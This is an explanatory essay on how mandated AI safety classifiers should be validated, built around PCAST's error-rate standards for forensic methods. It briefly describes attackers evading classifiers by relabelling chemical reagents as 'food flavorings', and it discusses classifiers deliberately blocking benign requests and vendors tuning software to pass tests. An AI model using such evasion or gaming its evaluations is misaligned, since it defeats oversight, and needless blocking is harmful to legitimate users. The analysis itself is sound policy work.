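# What error-rate evidence should be required before a mandated AI safety classifier is deployed

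## What is a mandated safety classifier, and how can it be wrong?

A safety classifier is software that sorts items into harmful and harmless, so that a company can block, review or report the harmful ones. The items may be questions people ask an AI model, the model's answers, photographs on a messaging service, or files that tell a 3D printer what to make. Many companies run these classifiers voluntarily. A classifier is *mandated* when a law, a regulator or a government order requires it or makes it a condition of offering a product.

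Every classifier makes mistakes. Those mistakes are mostly a matter between a company and its customers while use is voluntary, but once the state requires a classifier, someone has to decide before it is deployed how many mistakes are too many and what test would reveal them. Forensic scientists have long argued over the same questions about fingerprint and bullet-mark comparisons.

There are few mandates so far, and some have not yet taken effect. In the UK, *Accreditation for terrorism/CSEA content detection technology* (2026) describes the power of Ofcom, the communications regulator, to order an online service to use approved technology against terrorism content or child sexual exploitation and abuse (CSEA) content. In May 2026 New York legislators passed a ban on selling any 3D printer that lacks technology to block the printing of guns, which is now in the state code as New York State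 Senate's *Three-dimensional printers* (2026). California passed a similar ban in September, but the bill text in GovBuddy's *AB 2047* (2026) says it takes effect only if the standards body ASTM International first publishes a standard showing that the technology is feasible. In June 2026 the US government put export controls on Claude Fable 5, a model from the AI company Anthropic, after researchers got round its safeguards. The government lifted the controls 18 days later, by which time Anthropic had trained a stricter classifier. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) does not describe that classifier as a formal condition, so this is a borderline case of a mandate.

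The European Union has not gone as far. A temporary rule lets platforms scan messages for child abuse material but does not require them to. It expires in April 2028 at the latest, according to Telecompaper's *EU reinstates ePrivacy derogation to allow online checks*. In June 2026, EU governments and the European Parliament were still arguing over whether services may choose to scan everyone or must scan suspects, as Meister (2026) reported in *Trilog zur Chatkontrolle geht in entscheidende Phase*.

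### From an item to a decision

Safety classifiers vary considerably in what they check. Anthropic's first system of this kind for chatbots checked the prompt and the reply separately. Attackers exploited this by getting a model to call chemical reagents "food flavorings", so that the reply looked harmless when checked without the prompt. *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* describes Anthropic's later version, which checks the prompt and reply together, along with the model's internal activations, the numbers that the network computes on its way to an answer. According to Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable 5*, the checks on Fable 5 also cover memory, files and web search results, so text that a person never typed can trigger a block.

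For images, the simplest tool is hash matching. The software computes a short fingerprint of each picture and compares it with the fingerprints of known illegal pictures. This finds copies and near-copies, but detecting new illegal pictures requires a classifier that has learned from examples. Printers that block gun designs might use either method. *N.Y. Executive Law Section 837-AA* (Public.Law) covers any software that evaluates design files to determine whether they could produce a firearm or certain parts. Fortune (2026) described printers that would compare each design with a digital library of gun parts and reject similar ones.

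Whatever the input, a classifier usually produces a score, say between 0 and 1, for how strongly the item resembles harmful ones. A score of 0.8 need not mean an 80% chance of harm, because that depends on how the developers built the scale. Somebody then chooses a threshold, and the software flags items that score above it and lets the rest through. Changing the threshold can change which items are flagged, so the same program with a different threshold is effectively a different classifier for anyone subject to it.

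### Counting the mistakes

In this hypothetical example, 1,000 requests reach an AI model, 100 of them are actually harmful, and the company sets the threshold at 0.5.

| | Flagged | Let through | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful | 90 (caught) | 10 (misses) | 100 |
| Harmless | 45 (false positives) | 855 (correctly passed) | 900 |
| Total | 135 | 865 | 1,000 |

Statisticians call this a confusion matrix, and all the usual error measures come out of it:

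- The **base rate** is the share of all items that are harmful: 100 / 1,000, or 10%.
- The **false positive rate** is the share of harmless items that the classifier flags: 45 / 900, or 5%.
- The **miss rate**, also called the false negative rate, is the share of harmful items that it fails to flag: 10 / 100, or 10%. Many papers give the other side of this figure, the 90% caught, and call it recall.
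- **Precision** is the share of flagged items that are harmful: 90 / 135, or about 67%.

The false positive rate is the share of harmless items that the software flags, while precision is the share of flagged items that are actually harmful. People often confuse the two because both involve harmless items that are flagged. If a tool flags only 5% of harmless requests, a third of all the requests it flags could still be harmless. Precision also depends on the traffic, and it falls as harmful items become rarer, even if the software doesn't change.

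Ofcom's glossary defines accuracy as the proportion of all cases that the technology gets right. Here it is 945 out of 1,000, or 94.5%. That is less impressive than it sounds, because a program that never flagged anything would score 90%.

### Moving the threshold

Now suppose the company raises the threshold to 0.8, so that a request has to look more clearly harmful before the software flags it. The software catches 70 of the 100 harmful requests and wrongly flags 9 of the 900 harmless ones. The false positive rate drops from 5% to 1%, and precision rises to 70 / 79, about 89%, but the miss rate triples from 10% to 30%. The higher threshold reduces false alarms at the expense of more misses, without making the software any better at telling harmful requests from harmless ones.

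Single-number summaries hide this. At the second setting, accuracy rises to 96.1% and the F1 score, a common measure that combines precision and recall, rises slightly from 0.77 to 0.78, even though 20 more harmful requests get through. Either error rate therefore means little unless the other is reported with it, at a stated threshold. Engineers often draw the whole range of choices as a receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve, which plots the share of harmful items caught against the false positive rate at every threshold.

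Anthropic deliberately sets its cybersecurity classifiers to block some requests that are probably benign, and calls these requests a "safety margin". It made this margin much larger for Fable 5 than for any earlier launch. Anthropic reported that its stricter classifier of June 2026 blocked the technique behind the export controls in over 99% of cases. It acknowledged that this classifier would also flag benign coding and debugging requests more often, but gave no figure for the increase.

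A classifier can reduce both errors at once only if it gets better at telling the two kinds of item apart. In August 2026 Anthropic rewrote the rules behind its biology classifier, retrained it, and reported in *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) that biology-related blocks had fallen by about 85%. Raising the threshold would also reduce blocks, so that figure alone does not show whether the classifier became more accurate. The miss rate before and after the change would show this, but Anthropic said only that it had verified that the new version "would still generally trigger" on harmful and dual-use research content.

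### Harmless according to whom

Filling in the table requires knowing which 100 requests were harmful, which is often hard to determine. A scientist developing a live vaccine has to grow the pathogen the vaccine protects against, and may have legitimate reasons to ask a model about it. Anthropic treats much of this professional biology as dual-use and intends to block it. If the classifier blocks the scientist's question, it is working as intended, so the block isn't counted as a false positive, though the scientist would presumably consider it one.

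Error rates also depend on the legal definition of harm. Under the UK's Online Safety Act, a service judges content illegal if it has "reasonable grounds to infer" an offence, which Ofcom notes is not a criminal threshold. Flagging an item can therefore be correct even though no court would convict anyone over it. In New York, the forbidden category includes a "major component" of a firearm, but the design file for a plain tube may not show whether it is a gun barrel or a piece of plumbing. A test that defines harm more loosely or tightly than the law does will give the wrong error rate under that law.

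### What happens after a flag

The lightest consequence of a flag is a second automated check. In Anthropic's two-stage design, a first check that uses little compute screens all traffic and passes anything suspicious to a stronger one. Many false positives are acceptable in the first check because the user never notices them.

A switch to a weaker model inconveniences the user a little more. When the Fable 5 classifiers block a request in Anthropic's own apps, an older or less capable model usually answers instead, and the user sees a notice of the switch. Users can turn off automatic switching, but the classifiers still block the request and the conversation pauses. An outright refusal leaves the person without an answer or, when the classifier controls a printer, without a print.

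Human review means that an employee looks at the flagged item. This takes staff time and reduces the user's privacy, but the reviewer can correct a mistake. The service may then take more serious steps, such as removing the content, closing the account or reporting the person to the police. UK services must report the CSEA content they detect to the National Crime Agency. According to Mondaq, this duty does not require them to run any particular detection technology, so a service can be required to report content found by a classifier it chose to run.

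On a service that handles a million harmless items a day, a classifier with a false positive rate of 0.1% wrongly flags 1,000 of them daily. If each flag leads to a switch of model, a thousand people get a somewhat worse answer. If each goes to a reviewer who needs two minutes, the company has about 33 hours of extra work a day, which is tiresome but affordable. If each went straight to the police, the service would be reporting a thousand harmless items a day, which would be very hard to defend.

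The rate per item also differs from the rate per person. Someone who sends 1,000 harmless messages, each with an independent 0.1% chance of a false flag, has a 63% chance of at least one false flag (1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰). Real errors are not independent, because they cluster on people who write about subjects such as medicine or computer security. As a result, most users get few false flags and a small number get many. A rule that closed an account after one flag would need a far lower error rate than a rule that only refused the flagged request.

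Human reviewers see only what the classifier flags, so they can correct false positives but not misses. If the classifier misses a request for attack code or a gun part, the provider can no longer control the harm once the model has answered or the printer has finished. A missed photograph may still be found later if a user complains.

Anthropic already uses its error rates in a small way, to decide when to charge for blocked requests. It charges for some requests that it blocks before the model has produced any output, but only in biology and two other categories, where it says its false positive rates are lowest. If people don't know that a classifier has acted on their request, they cannot complain about it, and the error goes uncounted. Fortune (2026) reported that Fable 5 had launched with a hidden safeguard against some kinds of AI development work, and that Anthropic then made it visible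 and apologized for "the wrong tradeoff".

### What changes when the state requires it

Someone blocked by a voluntary classifier can try a competitor's model or apply for an exemption. Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program*, for example, gives approved security professionals a version with less blocking. The New York ban gives people much less choice, since it covers every 3D printer sold or delivered in the state. In the UK, Ofcom addresses each order, called a Technology Notice, to one provider, so users could in principle move to another service. But moving helps little if everyone they know stays on the old one.

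A provider under a mandate also loses the freedom to change its classifier on its own. Anthropic loosened its biology classifier about two months after launch because it judged the old one too broad, and it didn't need anyone's permission. A Technology Notice can bind a provider for up to 36 months after the compliance deadline. A company that found its required tool flagging family holiday photos could not simply switch it off. It could add human moderators, and Ofcom can require it to run a complaints procedure for UK users, but both deal with false positives after the classifier has produced them.

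Finally, the state has in effect vouched for the software. In the UK this is explicit, because Ofcom, or someone it appoints, has to accredit a tool against the government's *Minimum standards of accuracy in the detection of terrorism and CSEA content*, published in September 2026. A moderator may well hesitate to overrule a flag from an accredited tool, and a user will find it harder to dispute. Elsewhere the state's backing could be weaker. California's justice department may let printer manufacturers certify their own products. In New York a working group of experts will recommend the performance standards. The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital-rights group, objects that the working group has no peer review requirements and could fill up with companies that stand to profit. The working group can also report that the technology is not feasible, and the state then need not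 issue any rules until the group decides that it is.

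## What does forensic science ask for before a method is relied on?

US judges were deciding how much proof a method needs long before legislatures considered mandating AI classifiers. In 1923, in *Frye v. United States*, a federal appeals court refused to admit results from an early lie detector because the technique had not gained "general acceptance" in its field. This rule largely let the profession that used a method decide how much proof was enough.

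In *Daubert v. Merrell Dow Pharmaceuticals* (1993), the Supreme Court made federal trial judges responsible for determining whether the reasoning behind expert testimony is scientifically valid. The Court listed several things to consider, such as whether anyone has tested the technique, whether other scientists have reviewed it, and its "known or potential" rate of error. It did not say how low that rate should be, and courts continued to admit fingerprint and bullet comparisons whose error rates nobody had properly measured.

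By 2016, DNA testing had cleared 342 convicted people in the US, according to PCAST's *Forensic Science in Criminal Courts* (2016). Roughly half of those cases had relied in part on untested forensic methods or unfounded claims about accuracy. Santae Tribble, for example, spent more than 20 years in prison for murder after an FBI analyst linked hair from a stocking mask to him. DNA tests later showed that none of the 13 hairs were his and that one came from a dog.

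In 2009, a committee of the US National Research Council reviewed the forensic sciences at the request of Congress. It concluded that bitemark and gun-mark comparisons, among others, were being used in criminal trials "without any meaningful scientific validation, determination of error rates ...". In 2015, President Obama asked the President's Council of Advisors on Science and Technology (PCAST) what still needed to be done. PCAST reviewed more than 2,000 papers, set out the evidence a method should have, and checked seven methods against it.

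### Two kinds of validity

PCAST dealt only with methods that compare features, such as fingerprints or bullet marks, to judge whether two samples come from the same source. A false positive here is a declared match between samples from different sources.

A method has *foundational validity* if repeated tests show that it can do its task at a known error rate that suits the intended use. The same examiner should usually reach the same answer twice, and different examiners should usually agree. Above all, studies must have measured how often the method produces a false match and how often it identifies a true one. *Validity as applied* concerns the case at hand. The examiner must have shown in tests that they can use the method, must have used it properly, and must not claim more accuracy than the studies support.

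If examiners as a group wrongly match 1 in 300 pairs of reasonably clear fingerprints, that error rate may be low enough to give the method foundational validity for clear prints. But a court can infer very little from it about a match made from a badly smudged print, or by an examiner who has never passed a realistic test.

The evidence needed to establish foundational validity depends on the method. If the procedure is so precisely defined that a machine could follow it, as in the analysis of DNA from a single person, scientists can test each step separately. Fingerprint and bullet examiners rely on judgment at the crucial points, so scientists can't test their steps separately. For these subjective methods, PCAST accepted only black-box studies, in which researchers give examiners many problems with known answers and count the mistakes.

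PCAST ruled out several substitutes for error-rate evidence, including experience, training, professional certification and accreditation, all of which pseudosciences can have too. Experience is a poor guide to accuracy because examiners rarely find out whether they were right. A former head of the FBI's fingerprint unit testified to an error rate of one in 11 million because the FBI knew of only one mistake in 11 million identifications over 11 years. That figure assumes the FBI had discovered every mistake. A company that estimated its classifier's false positives from user complaints would be making the same assumption.

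### What a proper test looks like

PCAST set six conditions for the studies that are supposed to validate a method:

1. They use enough examiners, and enough samples of the kind and quality found in real cases.
2. Neither the examiners nor the people they deal with know the right answers.
3. The researchers fix the design and analysis in advance and do not change them after seeing the results.
4. People with no stake in the outcome run or oversee the work.
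5. Other scientists can get the data, software and results.
6. Separate groups carry out several studies and reach similar conclusions.

PCAST also said that a jury should hear the upper 95% confidence bound, which is the highest false positive rate reasonably compatible with the test results, because a small study can find no errors through luck. If examiners make no false matches in 100 independent comparisons, the true rate could still be as high as 3%. PCAST excluded "inconclusive" answers when it calculated these rates.

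PCAST was much less definite about how low the rate has to be. In an appendix, it set a ceiling of 5% and added that some uses may call for a considerably lower rate. Otherwise it asked only for accuracy "appropriate to the intended application", so whoever applies the standard has to decide what rate is low enough for a given use.

To test validity as applied, PCAST wanted each examiner to take regular proficiency tests, run by a disinterested third party, on samples as difficult as those in real casework. Ideally the examiners wouldn't know which cases were tests, just as US airport screeners don't know which bags contain weapons planted by their own agency. But commercial pressure seems to push testing firms toward easier tests. The president of the leading US testing firm told a federal commission in 2015 that "easy tests are favored by the community."

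### Fingerprints

The Justice Department described fingerprinting as infallible in a 1984 publication, and the public seems to have believed it. Mock jurors in one experiment guessed that examiners declare a false match about once in 5.5 million comparisons. In 2004 an FBI examiner wrongly matched a print from the Madrid train bombings to Brandon Mayfield, an American in Oregon, with "100 percent certainty". Reviewers found that the examiners had begun to see features in the Madrid print because they had seen them in Mayfield's prints.

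FBI scientists and their collaborators published the first large black-box study in 2011. They assembled 744 pairs of prints, 520 from the same finger and 224 from different fingers. To make the different-finger pairs realistically hard, they searched a database of 58 million fingerprints for close lookalikes. Each of 169 examiners then judged about 100 pairs. The examiners made 6 false matches in 3,628 conclusive comparisons of different fingers, a rate of 1 in 604 with an upper bound of 1 in 306. They correctly matched 92.5% of the same-finger pairs.

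The Miami-Dade police in Florida ran the second study, completed in 2014, and found a much higher error rate. Their examiners made 42 false matches in 995 conclusive comparisons, or 1 in 24, with an upper bound of 1 in 18. The researchers hadn't searched a large database for lookalikes, so the test should if anything have been easier than the FBI's. They suspected that 35 of the 42 errors were clerical, such as writing down the wrong answer. Without those 35 the upper bound would be 1 in 73, but a clerical error can also send someone to prison. PCAST refused to leave them out, because the researchers could not be sure which errors were clerical and because dropping errors after seeing the results breaks the third condition.

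Based on these two studies, PCAST found that fingerprint comparison has foundational validity, but that its false positive rate is much higher than most jurors would expect. It wanted juries to hear both upper bounds, and that examiners in both studies knew they were taking a test and may do worse in ordinary work.

### Firearms

Firearms examiners compare the tiny marks that a gun leaves on bullets and cartridge cases. Their professional association tells them to declare a common source when two sets of marks are in "sufficient agreement", which it defines as agreement so close that the examiner considers another source a practical impossibility. PCAST pointed out that this definition is circular, and that only a test could show whether examiners who follow the rule are right.

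Firearms examiners had been tested, and in four widely cited studies they made only 2 false matches in more than 10,000 answers. But these were *closed-set* studies, in which every bullet or cartridge case came from one of the guns provided, so an examiner could get a perfect score by picking the closest match each time. The director of the Defense Forensic Science Center, a US military laboratory, compared such tests to a Sudoku, where each answer helps to fill in the rest. In real cases, the right gun may not be among those the examiner has.

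When researchers in Miami-Dade included two samples from a gun that the examiners had not been given, the false positive rate was about 100 times higher. The Defense Forensic Science Center then helped fund a fully open test at the Ames Laboratory, a national laboratory with no ties to law enforcement. Each of 218 examiners received 15 separate problems made with 25 new pistols of the same model. The samples came from different guns in 10 of the problems, but the examiners did not know how many problems were like this. PCAST's figures for false positives in the main studies are as follows.

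| Study | False matches / conclusive comparisons | Best estimate | Upper bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fingerprints, FBI | 6 / 3,628 | 1 in 604 | 1 in 306 |
| Fingerprints, Miami-Dade | 42 / 995 | 1 in 24 | 1 in 18 |
| Firearms, four closed-set studies | 2 / 10,207 | 1 in 5,103 | 1 in 1,612 |
| Firearms, Miami-Dade (partly open) | 4 / 192 | 1 in 48 | 1 in 21 |
| Firearms, Ames Laboratory | 22 / 1,443 | 1 in 66 | 1 in 46 |

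The gap between the closed and open tests is probably the most useful result here for anyone judging a supplier's accuracy claim. Examiners with similar training did extremely well when the test gave away part of the answer, but only moderately well when it didn't. A large sample doesn't correct for this. The closed-set studies had by far the most comparisons, so their upper bound on the error rate looks reassuringly low, but it is the wrong bound to rely on because it only covers tests that give examiners that help.

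In 2016, PCAST considered the Ames study properly designed but concluded that firearms comparison still fell short of foundational validity because no second group had repeated the result. It left courts to decide whether to admit such evidence, and asked that any jury that hears it also be told the figures of 1 in 66 and 1 in 46.

### Bitemarks and DNA software

Bitemark comparison did far worse. When researchers showed photographs of 100 injuries to 38 certified bitemark analysts, the analysts agreed unanimously in only 4 cases on whether there was enough evidence to say if the injury was a human bite. In another study, certified analysts compared bitemarks with the teeth of three people. When none of the three had made the mark, the analysts still matched it to one of them 17% of the time.

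The field had earlier relied on a 1984 calculation that put the chance of two people having the same tooth pattern at less than one in six trillion. It rested on the untested assumption that the different measurements of a person's teeth vary independently. Other researchers later compared 344 dental casts and found 32 five-tooth matches, although the same kind of model gave less than a one in a million chance of finding even one. PCAST concluded that bitemark analysis was far from meeting the standard and advised against spending much money trying to rescue it. Some practitioners objected that prosecutors would lose cases without it. PCAST answered that the need for a method is a reason to develop a valid one but does not justify using an invalid one.

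PCAST also reviewed software that works out whose DNA is in a mixture from several people. It accepted some of these programs, but only for mixtures of up to three people in which the smallest contributor supplied at least 20% of the DNA, because too few tests existed outside that range. In an addendum, PCAST (2017) described a New York murder case in which two competing programs gave conflicting results on whether a sample contained a trace of the defendant's DNA, about 1% of the total. The developer of one program, Mark Perlin, told PCAST that testing was unnecessary because it was mathematically impossible for his method to implicate the wrong person. PCAST was not persuaded. The mathematics may well be sound, but the program also relies on assumptions about how DNA profiles behave, and only tests on real mixtures can show whether those assumptions hold.

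### Did PCAST invent its criteria?

In its *Comments on* the PCAST report (2016), issued the same day as the report, the FBI agreed that forensic science needs high standards but accused PCAST of creating its own criteria without showing that other scientists accept them. It also complained that PCAST had not said how many black-box studies are enough and had ignored "numerous published research studies" that seemed to qualify.

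The evidence did not support the claim that PCAST had ignored studies. PCAST asked for the missing studies, received 26 written responses, and considered the more than 400 papers they cited, most of which it had already reviewed. In December 2016 the Justice Department, which includes the FBI, told PCAST that it had no additional studies. The FBI had a fair point about the number of studies, since PCAST had asked for "multiple" studies in its 2016 report without giving a figure. In the addendum, PCAST specified at least two.

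The complaint that PCAST invented its criteria is harder to judge. The individual conditions are not unusual. PCAST itself cited clinical trials, which people independent of the sponsor run and for which US drug regulators require researchers to fix their analysis in advance. The FBI's complaint that PCAST applied its criteria inconsistently is stronger. Fingerprint comparison passed even though, as PCAST acknowledged, the FBI had a stake in its own study. The two fingerprint studies also produced error rates of 1 in 604 and 1 in 24, which are hard to reconcile with the requirement of "similar conclusions", and the second study's upper bound of 5.4% exceeds PCAST's own 5% ceiling. Firearms comparison failed with one study, by an independent laboratory, that had an upper bound of 2.2%.

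This outcome can be defended, because two studies that disagree at least show that the error rate varies a lot between settings, which a single study can't show. But passing the test depended more on the number of studies than on the number of errors, so a regulator who copied the standard would also have to set a maximum error rate.

### Are black-box studies the only way?

The Department of Justice announced in 2016 that it would not follow PCAST's recommendations. It explained its reasons more fully in a later statement, which cites court rulings as recent as November 2020. The Department rejected the claims that a method must meet all of PCAST's design criteria and that only black-box studies can establish an error rate.

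Part of the Department's case is that PCAST was wrong to class these methods as metrology, the science of measurement. The Department says the standard vocabulary of metrology limits measurement to properties with a magnitude. Fingerprint examiners look at patterns and report their conclusions in words such as "source identification", so by this definition they are not measuring anything. The Department may be right about the definition, but I doubt it matters much.

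An examiner who declares that two prints share a source is either right or wrong, so researchers can count the errors whether or not anyone calls the procedure measurement.

The Department also made a legal argument. In *Kumho Tire v. Carmichael* (1999), the Supreme Court allowed judges to consider an expert's personal knowledge and experience when they assess reliability, and the official notes to the federal rule on expert testimony say that experience alone can be a sufficient basis. This is a good argument about what courts may admit, which PCAST had left to the courts, but it doesn't supply an error rate.

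In 2016, several forensic organizations agreed that testing was valuable but suggested that a method could be valid without it. PCAST's addendum answered that none of them had named another way to establish how reliable a subjective method is. One group compared forensic examiners to doctors, who often rely on experience to treat patients. PCAST replied that a doctor acts with the patient's consent and for the patient's benefit. A defendant has not consented to a fingerprint comparison, and people subject to a mandated classifier have not consented to its use.

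The objection to an all-or-nothing list of criteria is stronger, since imperfect studies still contain information. Stephen Bunch, a firearms researcher, reanalyzed a small study of eight FBI examiners and estimated an upper bound of 4.3%, which is compatible with the Ames result. PCAST conceded in the addendum that judges might reasonably ask whether one proper study plus several weaker ones is enough for legal purposes. It made no such allowance for closed-set studies, because their design hides errors that a court needs to know about.

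### Reading the upper bound

An upper bound is easy to mistake for the likely error rate. In October 2016, a federal court in Illinois wrote in *United States v. Chester* that the Ames study had found a false positive rate "between 1 in 66 and 1 in 46". But 1 in 66 is the best estimate and 1 in 46 is the upper bound, and the true rate could just as well be lower than 1 in 66. David Kaye, a law professor who writes about statistics, calculated a two-sided 95% interval of 0.96% to 2.30%, or about 1 in 104 to 1 in 43, in *PCAST and the Ames Bullet Cartridge Study* (Forensic Science, Statistics & the Law, 2016).

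The best estimate is the right starting point for predicting how many false matches examiners will make. But someone deciding whether to allow a method at all has good reason to use the upper bound, because the uncertainty from a small study then counts against the people who want to use the method. They can usually lower the bound by testing more.

Kaye found a more serious mistake in the same ruling. The court treated the false positive rate as the chance that a declared match is wrong, but that chance, like precision, also depends on the miss rate and the base rate. Kaye suggested that PCAST may have encouraged the error by giving no miss rate for firearms examiners, although the Ames study had measured one. In that study, examiners reached a conclusion in 1,079 same-gun comparisons and wrongly decided that the guns were different in 4 of them.

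An average also hides differences between examiners. In the Ames study, 5 of the 218 examiners made 20 of the 22 false matches, so the figure of 1 in 66 describes hardly any individual examiner. Kaye asked whether a second examiner's check should also count. If the two made mistakes independently, the chance of both declaring the same false match would be 1.52% of 1.52%, or about 1 in 4,300. The Justice Department had proposed this kind of multiplication to PCAST, which rejected it because two examiners may well make the same mistake on the same pair of samples. Nobody had measured how much a second check reduces false matches.

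### Firearms evidence since 2016

In a second large firearms study, *Accuracy and comparison decisions by forensic firearms examiners* (Monson, Smith and Peters, 2023), 173 volunteers made 8,640 comparisons with three types of firearm. The estimated false positive rates were 0.66% for bullets and 0.93% for cartridge cases. These rates include inconclusive answers in the total, so the comparable figure from the first Ames study is 1.0% rather than 1.5%. As in the first study, a small number of examiners made most of the errors.

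Courts have responded in different ways. The Department of Justice listed ten opinions from 2016 to 2020 that cited PCAST to support limiting firearms evidence, while the *Chester* court admitted the testimony and counted an error rate of about 2% in its favor. Since December 2023, the federal rule has expressly required the side offering an expert to show that the testimony more likely than not meets the reliability requirements.

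Maryland's highest court was stricter in *Abruquah v. State*, decided in June 2023. It held, by four votes to three, that the trial judge should not have let an examiner testify without qualification that bullets from a murder scene came from the defendant's gun. The court found that the studies could support testimony that the marks on the bullets were consistent with that gun, but not that the gun had fired them.

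## Which parts of the forensic standard carry over to a classifier?

In *Abruquah*, the Maryland court found that the firearms studies supported a weaker claim than the examiner wanted to make. A regulator can likewise ask what claim a classifier's tests support. Much of PCAST's standard works for software as well as for people, because anyone can count errors on cases with known answers. But a request to an AI model often lacks the kind of known answer that a fired cartridge case has.

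### Translating the terms

For a classifier, foundational validity means evidence that this type of software can do the task the law requires. Suppose a law requires AI providers to block requests for working attack code. Before anyone considers a particular product, several groups should have shown that such software can distinguish these requests from ordinary security work. They should also have measured how often it misses the former and how often it wrongly blocks the latter.

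The scope of "this kind" is less clear. Hash-matching tools all work in roughly the same way, so testing one tells us something about the others, but two classifiers trained on different examples may have little in common except their purpose. In that case, foundational validity shows only that the task is possible, and the regulator has to rely much more on evidence about the specific product.

For a classifier, the counterpart of validity as applied is evidence that should cover the software version, threshold, language and service to be used in deployment. If a vendor tests its classifier on English chatbot questions at a threshold of 0.8, and a provider runs an updated version at 0.5 for Spanish-speaking programmers, the published error rates are for a different system.

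*Inconclusive decisions and error rates in forensic science* (2024), by Swofford, Lund and colleagues at the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), distinguishes *method performance* from *method conformance*. Performance is how well a method tells two kinds of case apart, and conformance is whether the analyst followed the method. Conformance is hard to check in firearms work because examiners interpret the same categories differently. It should be easy to check for software, since an inspector can compare the version and threshold in use with those in the test report.

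The NIST scientists want analysts to report how the method performed on samples most like the evidence in the case. Reed reports in *Texas Forensic Science Commission Supports NIST Recommendations* that Texas has set up a working group to put this into practice. A classifier vendor could do the equivalent by reporting separate error rates for each language and type of request, instead of one average.

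A classifier should be tested repeatedly after launch, as forensic examiners are through proficiency tests, because both the software and the ways of evading it change. The Houston Forensic Science Center offers a good model. Undark's *Rifling Through the Evidence* (2026) describes how, in 2015, its managers began slipping mock samples into routine casework without telling examiners which ones they were. A regulator could similarly plant requests with known answers in a service's live traffic without telling the vendor which ones they are.

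### Faults that a classifier test can inherit

*Methodological Problems in Every Black-Box Study of Forensic Firearm Comparisons* (Cuellar, Vanderplas and colleagues, 2024) reviewed 28 studies and concluded that all of them were invalid. This is harsher than PCAST, which thought the 2014 Ames study was properly designed. Even if the verdict is too harsh, the individual faults deserve serious attention because a classifier test can have all of them.

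All the black-box studies known to Khan and Carriquiry (*Shining a Light on Forensic Black-Box Studies*, 2023) relied on examiners who volunteered. The FBI/Ames study, the later firearms study with 173 volunteers, also required participants to belong to the examiners' professional association and work in an accredited public laboratory in the US.

Khan and Carriquiry checked the résumés of 60 firearms experts in a legal database. About 63% were current members of the association and 65% had public employers, but only 38.3% met both conditions. The experts weren't a random sample either, since the database leans toward federal cases. But the entry rules plausibly favored better examiners, because accredited laboratories must test their staff.

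In a classifier test, the equivalent is traffic picked by the vendor. A vendor that fills its harmless set with recipes and homework, and leaves out nurses asking about overdoses, will measure a misleadingly low false positive rate. Outsiders may not be able to tell. Singh and Devi (2026), in *Reliability and Admissibility of AI-Generated Forensic Evidence in Criminal Trials*, note that courts often don't know how representative a vendor's private test data are. This is easier to fix than in forensics, because a service that keeps logs can draw a random sample of its own requests, while nobody has a full list of firearms examiners to sample from.

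Forensic error-rate studies can have many missing answers. In the FBI/Ames study, about a third of the people who signed up never answered anything, and the rest left roughly 35% of their comparisons blank. In a palm-print study, 328 examiners enrolled but only 185 gave any decision on a pair of prints from different sources.

Blanks left at random mainly make the estimated error rate less precise, but if examiners skip the comparisons they would have got wrong, the estimate is too low. Khan and Carriquiry looked for signs of this in the palm-print data. Examiners employed outside the US were 18% of the participants but made half of the false positives. They were also 28.6% of those who left more than half of their items blank, compared with an expected 19.2%. Chance alone would produce a gap this large about 5% of the time, so the evidence is weak. Examiners from unaccredited laboratories,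 another group linked to more errors, showed a similar pattern, but two further groups did not.

To see how much missing answers could matter, Khan and Carriquiry simulated 173 examiners with 20 comparisons each and removed 17.9% of the answers. When the simulated examiners skipped 87% of the comparisons they would have got wrong, the false positive rate was 0.7% in the remaining answers, the same as in the real study, but 3.6% in the full set. The simulation shows how missing data can hide errors, but it does not estimate the real rate. In the data that the FBI/Ames researchers later released, which was only partial, all the false positives came from examiners who had answered everything. Khan and Carriquiry acknowledge that this doesn't fit the simulated pattern.

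Classifier developers create missing answers when they exclude items from a test. They may drop prompts that are too long, that crash the software or that labelers couldn't agree on, and these are probably harder than average. Suppose a vendor drops 100 harmless requests and reports 20 false positives in the remaining 2,000, or 1%. If the classifier would have wrongly flagged all 100, the rate is 120 in 2,100, or 5.7%. Others can do this calculation if the vendor publishes the number of dropped items.

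**Examiners may answer differently when they know they are being tested.** In Houston, 3 of 11 examiners identified mock samples, one of them because the gun smelled too old for a recent crime. In a 2025 paper led by the psychologist Nicholas Scurich, examiners who knew they had a mock sample were 43.5% more likely to answer "inconclusive", which avoids the risk of an error.

The evidence for this figure is weak. Critics told Undark that the data can't support firm conclusions, the journal is investigating the paper, and the laboratory's own director pointed out how few examiners took part. But the figure fits other evidence. Examiners in an earlier survey put the inconclusive rate in ordinary casework at about 20%, but the rate in studies has exceeded 50%.

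A classifier's developers know that a test is coming, even though the classifier itself can't get nervous about it. They can train it on published test items, or try many thresholds and report the one that scores best. Someone other than the developers therefore needs to keep the test items secret. Once the developers have seen the results and adjusted the software, the next test needs new items.

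An error-rate estimate is less certain when many test items come from the same few sources. The FBI/Ames researchers reported a 95% interval for the false positive rate on cartridge cases with an upper limit of 1.57%. But all of those comparisons came from 37 guns, and some guns leave marks that are much harder to compare than others. When Cuellar and colleagues allowed for this, the upper limit rose to at least 18%. A vendor that generates 10,000 attack prompts from 20 templates has the same problem. It learns a lot about those 20 kinds of attack, but much less about attacks in general than it would from 10,000 unrelated prompts.

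### Answers that are neither yes nor no

The Ames study shows how much can depend on a scoring rule. *A Study of False-Positive and False-Negative Error Rates in Cartridge Case Comparisons* (Baldwin, Bajic and colleagues, 2014) tested 218 examiners, each on ten sets of cartridge cases from different guns and five from the same gun. Examiners left two of the different-gun answers blank. The other different-gun answers were as follows.

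| Examiner's answer | Different guns | Same gun |
|---|---|---|
| Identification (same gun) | 22 | 1,075 |
| Inconclusive | 735 | 11 |
| Elimination (different guns) | 1,421 | 4 |
| Total | 2,178 | 1,090 |

The 22 identifications in the different-gun column are plainly false positives, but the 735 inconclusives can be scored in three ways:

- If an inconclusive is an acceptable answer, the false positive rate is 22 / 2,178, or 1.0%.
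- If inconclusives don't count at all, it is 22 / 1,443, or 1.5%.
- If an inconclusive is an error, the error rate is 757 / 2,178, or 34.8%.

Baldwin and colleagues used the method that gives 1.0%, and PCAST used the one that gives 1.5%. The treatment of inconclusives matters much less for same-gun sets, where counting them as errors raises the error rate from 0.4% to 1.4%.

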